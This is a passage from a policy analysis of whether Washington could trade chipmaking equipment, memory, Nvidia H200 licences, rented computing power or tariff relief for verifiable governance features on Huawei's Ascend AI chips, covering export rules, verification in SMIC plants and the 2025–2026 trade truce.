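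The rule hurts some foreign suppliers more than others. A new plant with a $10 billion equipment budget could spend at most $5 billion abroad. If lithography took a quarter of the budget, the plant could still import all its lithography machines, but it would have only $2.5 billion left for every other foreign tool. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese companies already make etching and deposition tools at or near the standard advanced chips require. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. An offer of American etching tools would therefore interest Beijing less each year.

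China is still far from replacing its imported lithography machines. It makes about five DUV machines a year, according to VietTimes, and at that rate would need nearly 70 years to replace the 343 it has from ASML, though output will no doubt grow. On EUV, Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

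Beijing can compare the value of servicing with the cost of the features. Suppose the features add 5 to 10 percent to the cost of each accelerator, Aarne and Petrie's illustrative range, and that Beijing values a chip at about its cost. Servicing is then worth the added hardware cost if losing it would cut China's accelerator output by more than 5 to 10 percent. If Beijing sees only an even chance that Washington will keep its word, that threshold rises to 10 to 20 percent. Inspectors in the plants would raise it further. Beijing is therefore likely to accept easily if the machines would stop within a year without servicing, and to refuse if Chinese engineers can maintain them.

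Beijing's behaviour suggests only moderate interest in lithography tools. In August 2025 its officials asked for memory chips but not for these tools. However, ASML was still servicing its machines in China then, so the officials had no reason to ask.

### Who would have to agree

Washington cannot by itself give China access to ASML's lithography machines, because the Dutch government licenses their export. American influence has worked mainly through pressure on The Hague. In 2019, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a post in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, an EUV machine bound for China contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister. The Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed.

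The Dutch would probably welcome an agreement that protected servicing and DUV sales. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025 (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026). The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing in November that his government was concentrating on stopping the MATCH Act. Dutch MPs have also appealed to Congress to rethink it (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said, "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven." But an offer of EUV would require The Hague to reverse a decision it has kept to since 2019.

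Japan also has influence over China's access to chipmaking equipment. Nikon supplied some of China's immersion lithography machines, according to Digital Today's *US Congress introduces bill to tighten chip tool export controls to China*. A servicing agreement that left out Tokyo Electron would keep the lithography machines running, but not all the tools used alongside them.

Washington would have difficulty using equipment access as an incentive whether or not the MATCH Act passes. China already gets servicing from ASML and Tokyo Electron, so without the act Washington has little to offer except the return of American service engineers, which the president could permit by regulation. If the act passes, Washington would have something valuable to give back, but the president would lose much of his power to do so. The House bill as introduced lets officials lift the controls on an ally's exports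 only if the ally adopts equivalent ones, and it has no exception for a deal with Beijing.

ChinaTalk regards limits set by Congress as an advantage in negotiations, since American officials can tell their Chinese counterparts that they aren't allowed to make concessions. Amuse on X objects that a negotiator gains nothing from having fewer choices. In a bargain over chip features, the objection is the stronger argument, because American officials would have to make a concession.

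The MATCH Act would leave some room to offer China equipment in exchange for governance features. It requires licences, with a policy of refusing them, so officials could in principle grant one. That would be hard to square with another clause, which requires them to certify to Congress every year that they review such applications under a policy of denial. The act would also expire after five years. A cleaner solution would be for Congress to add a waiver for plants whose accelerators all carry agreed features. None of the act's sponsors has proposed one, and it would go against their purpose. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, a summary by the sponsors, presents the act as a way to close loopholes in servicing.

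### Taking an offer back

If China receives a DUV machine with ten years of useful life and breaks the bargain after one, it keeps the machine for the other nine years, or 90 percent of its value. If the bargain instead supplies spare parts over the same ten years, and China holds a three-month reserve when it breaks the bargain, it keeps three months of supply, or 2.5 percent of the total.

This comparison assumes that the machine would keep running without ASML's help. If it would stop a year after servicing ended, China would get one more year of use instead of nine, and the sellers could take back most of the benefit they had delivered. They can do this only to the extent that China depends on foreign engineers and parts.

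That dependence also determines whether servicing is worth offering. Servicing is a valuable inducement only if China cannot maintain the machines alone. In that case, withdrawing it would also partly reverse the delivery of new machines, which would otherwise be a permanent concession. China can probably do some of the maintenance itself and is becoming more independent, and a cutoff would speed that up. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in the Hindustan Times, expects that the machines would then pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company with lithography ambitions, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. Washington could probably threaten a cutoff only once, and the threat would work better than carrying it out.

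Servicing can also transfer knowledge that can't be withdrawn afterwards. The House bill's definition includes training and the transfer of good maintenance practice. A bargain meant to be reversible should supply only sealed parts and repairs by visiting engineers, with no training. Supplying EUV machines would be the hardest to reverse, because the Shenzhen team would have a working machine to study even if ASML withdrew its engineers the day after China broke the deal.

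According to IO+, Beijing issued decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML would therefore risk punishment in China if it stopped servicing machines there on American orders. This would give Beijing more reason to trust a servicing agreement, but it would also make others doubt that ASML would cut off service. The deal would need a clause in which Beijing accepts in advance that ASML may stop servicing if verification fails.

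### Checking the chips through the plants

Conditions on chipmaking equipment are easier to verify than conditions on memory. Every Chinese AI chip company depends on SMIC, so a condition on servicing SMIC's advanced plants would cover Cambricon and Alibaba as well as Huawei, and verifiers would not need to track where each chip's memory came from.

Inspectors would still have to watch what those plants produce. SMIC makes phone processors on the same kind of lines as accelerators, so inspectors could not tell from a wafer count how many Ascends to expect. They would need records of which designs each line printed, and would have to compare the number of good dies with the number of chips registered for attestation. A low yield would make cheating easier. If SMIC printed 100,000 accelerator dies and reported 40 percent as good when the real figure was 45, it could divert 5,000 without changing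 the wafer count. To catch this, inspectors would have to examine the rejects or test a sample themselves.

Foreign companies' service engineers already work in Chinese chip plants every day, which may make some outside access easier for Beijing to accept. But ASML hires most of its engineers there locally, and neither ASML nor Beijing would want them to become inspectors. China would not need inspections to check that the other side was keeping the bargain, since SMIC would notice within days if parts stopped arriving.

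## How Beijing responded to the H20 and H200 chips

Memory and lithography machines would help China make its own accelerators. Washington has also offered China finished American accelerators, Nvidia's H20 in 2025 and the stronger H200 from December 2025. In return, it asked for a share of the revenue but never for governance features on Chinese chips. Beijing's responses therefore show how much it wanted foreign computing power when it had to give up very little.

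### The H20, from ban to refusal

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just inside American export limits. It sold hundreds of thousands of them in China and earned $12–15 billion there in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). In January 2025 DeepSeek released models that worked well on the chip, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy more. In April the Commerce Department banned the sales, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department said it would license the H20, and in August Washington settled on a 15 percent share of the revenue.

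By then Beijing had turned against the H20. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, hidden functions that would let an outsider locate it, monitor it or switch it off. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In December, when it announced monitoring software for large data centres, it again said that its processors "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and back doors", according to Asia Times. Customers choose whether to install the software, so Asia Times went too far in concluding that it would let Nvidia locate all its new chips overseas.

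Chinese officials told AI companies not to buy the H20, and Nvidia stopped making it. Brookings says that Nvidia sold none after the reversal. The H200 was a more serious offer than the H20, which Trump himself called "obsolete" when he defended the sales. The response to the H20 is therefore a poor guide to how much Beijing values computing power.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China, with 25 percent of the revenue going to Washington. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times said the H200 has nearly six times the H20's performance and called the 25 percent a tax on Chinese buyers.

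Chinese commentators had warned in November that the H200 would be a "sugar-coated bullet", Mao's phrase for a gift that weakens whoever takes it. After the announcement, some of them proposed that Chinese companies train models on the H200 and run the finished models on Chinese chips, since running models needs less powerful processors. Part of the H200's appeal was CUDA, the Nvidia software platform that most AI developers already use, so companies could start using the chips right away.

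In January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote the offer into its rules. Instead of presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and similar chips, it began to review applications case by case. The Russian trade-press article *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) lists some of the conditions. Exporters had to show that the sales would not come at the expense of American customers, buyers had to adopt procedures that support the export rules, and the chips had to be independently tested in the United States. The conditions required nothing of Huawei. Chinese officials who already suspected backdoors are unlikely to have been reassured by the testing, since it put the chips in an American laboratory before they reached China.

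### What China bought

Chinese companies applied to import 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures released in November and reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent got licences for all 150,000 chips it had requested, but Alibaba got 75,000 out of roughly 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Companies may have requested more chips than they expected to get, since applying costs little. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so 3.4 million would have added about three-quarters to China's current computing power, which the Institute for Progress estimates at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews.

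Beijing held Chinese companies back from buying. By the middle of May Nvidia had not sold them any H200 chips, although the US had cleared about ten firms to buy the chip. Trump said the Chinese "chose not to" buy because they wanted to develop their own. In June Brookings concluded that American chipmakers had zero share of China's AI chip market and no prospect of returning to dominance. That is hard to reconcile with IDC's count, in which Nvidia was the largest supplier in the first half of the year, presumably through other models or other channels.

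Beijing then let some H200s in. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* mentions official exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Sales then rose. Business Today puts Nvidia's revenue from H200s in China at $2.4 billion in the three months to late October, a quarter in which Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue worldwide.

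The reports of limited purchases are true. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion pays for 96,000 chips, or 11 percent of the number that Washington had licensed. That would add about 2 percent to China's total computing power. Beijing was probably not responsible for the whole gap between licensed and purchased chips, because the licences came with strict conditions and deliveries started late.

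The sales have stopped again. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November that the company had halted all H200 shipments to China, including those with American approval. According to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China. It is unclear whether Washington, Beijing or Nvidia wanted this, so the halt is weak evidence about Chinese demand.

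### Chips abroad and smuggled chips

Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres outside China, mostly in Southeast Asia, and buy smuggled ones.

The Institute for Progress expected rented chips to supply a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026, according to Nikkei Asia, as cited in Singh (2026), *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. For the end of 2027, the institute forecast nearly a third from rented chips and another 7 percent from smuggled ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. ServerNews reports that rented capacity would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s to 2.8 million, out of a Chinese total of 8.8 million. About 65 percent of the total would be American-designed. That would leave about a quarter of China's computing power coming from legally imported American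 chips, once rented and smuggled chips are excluded.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives a lower estimate of the share from renting, about a fifth as of November 2026. But rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, and ChinaTalk thinks they provide a third of the computing power that China can use to train the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

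Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total at the time. The Institute for Progress's 7 percent forecast for 2027 works out to 616,000 of 8.8 million, so the smuggled share falls mainly because the total grows so fast. But 616,000 is below Epoch AI's median for two years earlier, which leaves no room for new smuggling, so the Institute for Progress must have started from a lower estimate.

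| Estimate | Date | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | – | About a third |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | About a fifth | – |
| Institute for Progress | End of 2026 | A quarter | – |
| Institute for Progress | End of 2027 | Nearly a third | 7% |

In November 2026 Washington moved against renting. The new rule took effect on 19 November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how it works:

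- A supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides companies based in China with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The unit combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. ChinaTalk equates the threshold with about 760 H100s.
- Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading its Chinese customers across several connected buildings.
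- Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, except for buyers with American headquarters.

The rule may be weaker than it looks. It exempts computing power that serves only commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. ByteDance needs a lot of computing power for such systems, and officials will have to decide what qualifies. The rule may also stretch the bureau's legal authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had backed a bill in Congress to extend its authority.

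### Four explanations for Beijing's restraint

The timing of Beijing's response is consistent with distrust of American supply. Chinese companies had built their services on the H20 when Washington banned it, and Brookings thinks officials expected the same to happen with the H200. They had more reason to worry in November 2026. Within two weeks, Washington restricted rented chips and Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring back Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of selling to China who had just resigned as chief executive. US policy could go either way from there. But in August 2025, while Beijing was discouraging purchases of the H20, its officials asked for more high-bandwidth memory. Washington could cut off memory just as easily, so distrust cannot be the whole explanation.

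Beijing wanted imported memory but rationed the H200 to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The memory goes into Huawei's Ascend chips, while the H200 competes with them. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so H200 imports take few sales from it now. But they would keep developers on CUDA and delay adapting software to Chinese chips, a danger Paul Triolo sees in large H200 purchases. DeepSeek plans to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, but other large Chinese companies still depend on CUDA, according to Singh.

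Brookings finds a precedent in payment cards. In the early 2000s China kept out Visa and Mastercard, whose networks were better, while its own UnionPay developed. It lost a case at the World Trade Organization in 2012 and gave Mastercard a licence only in 2020, and Visa is still waiting for one. The precedent is better evidence of Beijing's patience than of the harm it would accept, because a shop with a worse card terminal loses a little convenience, whereas an AI company without enough chips falls behind its competitors abroad.

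Beijing's aim of protecting domestic chipmakers also explains why it allowed exceptions. Jin Mei, a Guangdong writer quoted in Asia Times, said in December 2025 that buyers had to seek approval case by case and explain why they needed Nvidia's chips instead of domestic ones. Governments restrict imports this way when they want their own industry to grow but still need the foreign product.

The fear of hidden controls is harder to judge, because Beijing had reason to voice it even if it only wanted to help Huawei. A government that was sure the H200 had a remote off-switch would be unlikely to let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy it. If it only suspected one, it might keep the chip out of state systems and accept some risk in commercial ones. The request for memory doesn't help distinguish this fear from protectionism, since a memory stack is a poor place to hide an off-switch. According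 to Asia Times, some observers thought Beijing worried less about Nvidia tracking its chips than about whether anyone could independently verify the promise that they had no off-switch.

The main evidence that China refused the H20 as a bargaining tactic is that Washington offered a far better chip within months. But Huang had lobbied hard for the H200, which is enough to explain the offer. Washington's share of the revenue also rose from 15 to 25 percent. If Beijing was holding out for better terms, it began to allow purchases in 2026 without any public sign of getting them.

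Protectionism and distrust together probably explain most of Beijing's response, since a government that fears another cutoff has more reason to build up its own suppliers.

### Chips as payment for features on Ascend

Beijing rationed H200s even though they came with no obligations on Chinese chips. It is unlikely to let inspectors into SMIC's plants to get more of them, so a larger H200 quota looks like a weak offer. Brookings also argues that Chinese officials care more about spreading good-enough AI through the economy than about having the best models, which would make foreign chips even less valuable to them. The companies that applied for 3.4 million H200s evidently want them more than officials do, but Beijing decides how many they can buy.

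The episodes are less clear evidence of how Beijing would view the features themselves, because nobody asked it to put any on Ascend chips. In 2025 it objected to functions in American chips that Americans might control. It might accept a function that Huawei designed and no outsider could control. Or it might object more strongly, because foreigners would then be checking Chinese chips.

Washington could make China's existing H200 purchases cheaper instead of larger. At last autumn's rate, China would spend $9.6 billion a year on H200s, and Washington's 25 percent share would be $2.4 billion. Governance features that add 5 to 10 percent to the cost of 1.5 million Ascends, at $20,000 each, would cost $1.5 billion to $3 billion. If Washington gave up its share and Nvidia passed on the saving, that would roughly cover the added hardware without bringing in more chips than Beijing wants. However,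 the money would go to companies such as ByteDance and Tencent while Huawei paid for the features, and it would not compensate Beijing for the inspections.

Since November, Washington has had something bigger to offer. It could license data centres abroad to rent chips to Chinese companies, on condition that new Ascends carry the agreed features. If a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, the million H100-equivalents that China rents are equivalent to 1.7 million 910Cs. Washington could also withdraw the offer quickly, because the chips never enter China and the operator can cut off its Chinese customers. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November after American officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk. But Beijing would see the cancellation as a reason not to depend on rented chips.

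The offer's value depends on how well the rule is enforced, because Chinese companies that can still rent through intermediaries do not need a licence. ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would set back the country's computing power for advanced training by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

A deal in which Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers would also reduce the American lead in computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* models such a deal and puts the lead at seven times in 2027, compared with twelve times under strict enforcement and no H200 licences. With the deal, the lead falls to five or three times by 2030, depending on how fast Chinese chip production grows.

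Beijing's reaction to the rule does not make clear how much it would concede to have the rule relaxed. The Commerce Ministry said that the restrictions violated understandings between Trump and Xi and warned of countermeasures, but by late November it had not imposed any. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said in a Bloomberg story republished by Hindustan Times that China's response would depend on how much the American measures hurt Chinese interests, especially those of its companies.

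## Tariffs, rare earths and the trade truce of 2025–2026

Washington could also offer Beijing something unrelated to chips, such as lower tariffs, in exchange for governance features. Negotiators call this issue linkage. Suppose governance features would cost Beijing $6 billion and be worth $9 billion to Washington, while a tariff cut would cost Washington $4 billion and be worth $8 billion to Beijing. Neither government would make its concession for nothing, but if they trade, Beijing gains a net $2 billion and Washington a net $5 billion.

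Unlike memory, lithography machines or H200s, tariff relief would not directly add to China's computing power, so McGuire and others who oppose loosening the chip controls would have less reason to object. But if one deal covers both trade and chips, a dispute about soybeans, for example, can end the chip inspections.

### The London offer of June 2025

In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven of the 17 rare-earth metals. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and it granted the licences more slowly than American companies wanted.

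When talks opened in London on 9 June, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said Washington expected to ease some export controls immediately after Chinese officials shook hands on a promise to release rare earths. Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* reports that he meant controls on "other semiconductors" and ruled out Nvidia's best chips, which he said included the H20. Officials were reportedly also considering relief for jet engines, which Washington had begun to restrict only in late May.

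As part of its concessions, the United States removed restrictions that were about two weeks old. The exclusion of the H20 lasted only until July, when the Commerce Department said it would license the chip. Officials' statements that they will never trade something are weak evidence of what they will do a month later.

### What each side suspended in Busan

In the autumn the two governments repeated this pattern with bigger measures. On 29 September the Commerce Department announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they own at least half of. On 9 October China responded with its broadest rare-earth controls yet, which also covered foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff. At the end of October he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to hold these measures back. The White House's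 *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) and a statement by MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, set out the main terms.

| Subject | United States | China | Original end | Current end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspended the Affiliates Rule | Suspended the controls of 9 October | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Tariffs | Halved the fentanyl tariff to 10 percent and suspended a 24 percent "reciprocal" tariff | Suspended retaliatory tariffs | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
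| Shipping | Suspended measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding | Suspended its countermeasures | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Critical minerals | – | Suspended its ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
| Soybeans | – | Promised to buy 25 million tonnes a year | End of 2028 | End of 2028 |

China also agreed to drop its investigations of American chip companies, including Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025). Neither government's list mentions the high-bandwidth memory that Chinese officials had asked for in August.

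In Busan, the two sides mostly agreed to lift restrictions they had imposed within the previous year. Neither sacrificed much by removing them, and either could reimpose them. Governance features would require China to build something new, so the Busan deal is a weaker precedent for them than it first appears.

The soybean pledge is a closer match because outsiders can count the purchases and it runs two years past the truce. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China was meeting the pledge in September 2026 but falling short on other farm goods. However, China can buy soybeans one shipment at a time and stop whenever it likes, whereas Huawei would have to pay for a new chip design before it received most of the benefit.

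The American and Chinese accounts of what was agreed at Busan also differ. The White House said that China would issue general licences for rare earths and other minerals, which would amount to removing the controls it had imposed since 2023. MOFCOM promised only to suspend the October measures. A year later, exporters still needed case-by-case licences for the original seven rare earths, according to Global Rift. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA (2026) that China's ban on mineral exports to American military users also remained. Trade can continue despite such ambiguity, but engineers need an exact specification to build a chip feature, so a chip deal would need a single technical text signed by both governments.

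### The truce as of early December 2026

On 23 September, after meeting China's vice premier, He Lifeng, Bessent announced the extension to 10 January. Bessent said the two had met to see whether they could do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". Both governments put the extension into effect in November. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule on hold. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) that BIS can bring the rule back without further notice.

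On 24 November China extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors, satellites and weapons. The suspension had been due to expire three days later. China imposed the ban in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

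The tariff part of the truce has changed more. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law, including the fentanyl and reciprocal tariffs. Washington could therefore no longer use that law to impose the tariffs it had suspended under the truce. Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026) describes how the administration is rebuilding its tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair trade practices after an investigation.

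On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed a 20 percent tariff on most Chinese goods, 10 percent on some, and none on others already dealt with in the two sides' trade talks. Tariffs Washington imposed earlier in the year over forced labour would count towards the 20 percent, while older ones over intellectual property would be added to it. Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026) adds that the rate could rise to 40 percent if China does not address American complaints about excess factory capacity. The public can comment until 5 January, and a hearing begins on 25 January, so the truce will run out before Washington sets the final rate.

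The two governments are also discussing tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each, as The Straits Times reported in September in *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). They had not finished when Trump visited Shenzhen in November. Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Florida on 14–15 December. In early December Trump told reporters that China would be represented there, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Putin nu se duce la Trump*. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investor website, reports that Beijing has announced that exporters of some legged robots will need licences from 29 December. If that is right, China will have one more restriction in January that it could offer to lift.

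### What the US trade representative ruled out

On 25 September 2026, Greer said that national-security export controls were not up for negotiation. Taken literally, this means the United States would not offer China memory, lithography tools or advanced chips in exchange for governance features, at least in the trade talks.

Greer's statement is hard to take quite literally, because two days earlier Bessent had extended the truce, and with it the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which widens a blacklist of companies that Washington considers threats to its national security or foreign policy. Greer was probably referring to the controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing doesn't accept the division anyway. According to Triolo, quoted in The Korea Times, Chinese officials regard any new control as a violation of the Busan agreement and would retaliate by restricting rare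 earths and the equipment used to process them.

Under Greer's position, Washington could still offer tariff relief in exchange for governance features on Huawei's Ascend chips, because the United States would not have to lift any export control. But neither government has put these features on its trade agenda. In the trade talks, Washington has asked for farm purchases and reliable supplies of minerals, and it handles AI risk in a separate dialogue.

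### Fitting a chip design into a two-month truce

A new accelerator usually takes two to three years from first design to volume production. The truce now runs two months at a time, so if Huawei started in January 2027 and needed 30 months, the two governments would have to renew it 15 times before the first chip with the new hardware left the factory. If each renewal had a 90 percent chance, the chance of all 15 would be 21 percent (0.9¹⁵). With one-year terms, the truce would need three renewals, and the chance of all three would be 73 percent. These figures are only illustrative, since a government that has renewed ten times would probably renew again. But they show why a deal on governance features would need longer terms than the current truce.

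The sequence below starts with what Huawei might do in firmware, and China receives tariff relief for each step after verifiers have checked it. It assumes that the 20 percent tariff takes effect and that Washington cuts it on a new basket of Chinese goods worth $30 billion a year, the same size as the basket under discussion.

| When | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Names the first Ascend model that will carry the features, and agrees their specification | Renews the truce for a year and agrees the basket of goods |
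| Late 2027 | Runs attestation in firmware on existing Ascends at one data centre and lets verifiers test it | Cuts the tariff on the basket from 20 to 15 percent |
| 2028 | Submits the finished design and test chips | Cuts it to 10 percent |
| Mid-2029 | Starts volume production, with the features on every new accelerator | Cuts it to zero as verifiers confirm that all new chips carry them |
| From 2030 | Registers or retires older chips | Asks Congress to make the cuts permanent |

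Each cut of five percentage points would save $1.5 billion a year in duty, and the full cut would save $6 billion. The added hardware on 1.5 million Ascends would cost $1.5 billion to $3 billion a year, by the same estimate as for the H200 offer. American importers pay the duty, so Chinese exporters would gain only part of the saving, through higher prices or more sales. If they gained half, the full cut would be worth $3 billion a year to China. That would cover the hardware but leave little or nothing to compensate Beijing for admitting inspectors, so Washington would probably have to offer a larger package of concessions.

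The sequence could fail at several points. At the start, Beijing would have to commit before it knew what tariff it was bargaining to reduce. A final rate of 10 percent would halve the value of the offer.

The firmware step could also fail, because firmware cannot add the private key that attestation needs to a chip that has already left the factory. If existing Ascends have no suitable key, verifiers would have very little to check until 2029. By then, at this year's expected rate of 1.5 million a year, Huawei would have sold another 3.75 million chips without the features.

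During 2028 Washington would be paying for a design that Huawei might never put into production. It could limit the loss by making the early tariff cuts smaller, but Huawei would then bear more of the design cost, and Beijing would have a reason to go slowly.

The deal would most likely break down over something other than chips. For example, China might miss a farm purchase, or Congress might pass the MATCH Act, and one government would bring back a measure it had suspended. The two governments could agree to keep the chip obligations, and the tariff cuts tied to them, even if the rest of the truce collapses. That would protect the inspections, but each government would have to keep those cuts in place during a trade war.

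### China's hold on refining and magnets

Mineral export controls let Beijing quickly punish a broken American promise. The US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony. The Straits Times reports that China's export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. If Huawei redesigned its chips and Washington then restored the tariffs, China could stop issuing mineral licences within days. Beijing would therefore have less to fear from an American breach than if it relied on imported memory.

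The United States has reason to doubt Chinese supplies. Bessent said after Busan that the Chinese had at times "proved to be unreliable partners" on rare earths. But a deal on chip features would not make the United States depend on China for anything it needed. If Huawei dropped the features, the United States could restore the tariffs and would have lost only the duties it had not collected.

The same minerals give Beijing less reason to offer chip features. In Busan, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China holding back its new rare-earth controls, which China can restore at any time. China can probably win further relief the same way. The package would include chip features only if Washington wanted them enough to ask for less of something else, and in Shenzhen Trump was still asking Xi to "do some more for our farmers".

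China's leverage may shrink as American companies find other suppliers. China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026, but only 9.6 percent, about 4,000 tonnes, went to the United States, according to *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026), an article on the same German investor website. From 1 January 2027, American defence contractors may no longer buy magnets made in China. But new refineries will take years to replace Chinese ones, so Beijing's threat should remain credible for at least the design phase of a chip deal.

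### American promises after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump has less room to deliver what he promised. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more tit-for-tat measures, including renewed Chinese restrictions on rare earths, once the new Congress meets in January.

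The midterms matter less for tariffs than for export controls. The administration can set, cut or waive Section 301 tariffs without a vote in Congress, and it can suspend the Affiliates Rule by regulation. On export controls, members of both parties were already backing the MATCH Act before the election, so the change of majority probably strengthens an existing trend. Morrison Foerster notes predictions of intense congressional oversight of the administration's handling of chip diversion to China. Congress would be hostile to a deal that relied on trusting Huawei, even if it had no vote on it.

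The administration is also divided. Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick was too slow to restrict some Nvidia chips. Guo said Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to". This confusion is a serious problem for a deal that would need the Treasury or the Trade Representative to cut tariffs and the Commerce Department to judge the chips.

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". His term ends in January 2029, about six months before volume production would begin in the sample sequence. The largest tariff cuts would be left to the next president, who could refuse to make them. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the cuts into law, but its members would have to vote for lower tariffs on China before any chip with the features existed. Beijing could ask for more of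 the concessions before 2029, when Washington would have the least evidence that the features work.

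## Matching features on American and allied chips

The United States could offer China memory, machine tools, finished chips or tariff cuts in exchange for features that only Chinese chips would carry. It could instead put the same features on American chips. Aarne and Petrie, like Scher and Thiergart, design their proposals for this kind of reciprocity.

If only Huawei's Ascend chips had governance features, Washington would learn what Chinese chips are doing, but Beijing would learn nothing about Nvidia's. Beijing probably has more to fear from secret training, because the American side has far more computing power. Matching features would give Beijing information that no memory quota could replace, and Chinese leaders could defend an equal agreement more easily at home.

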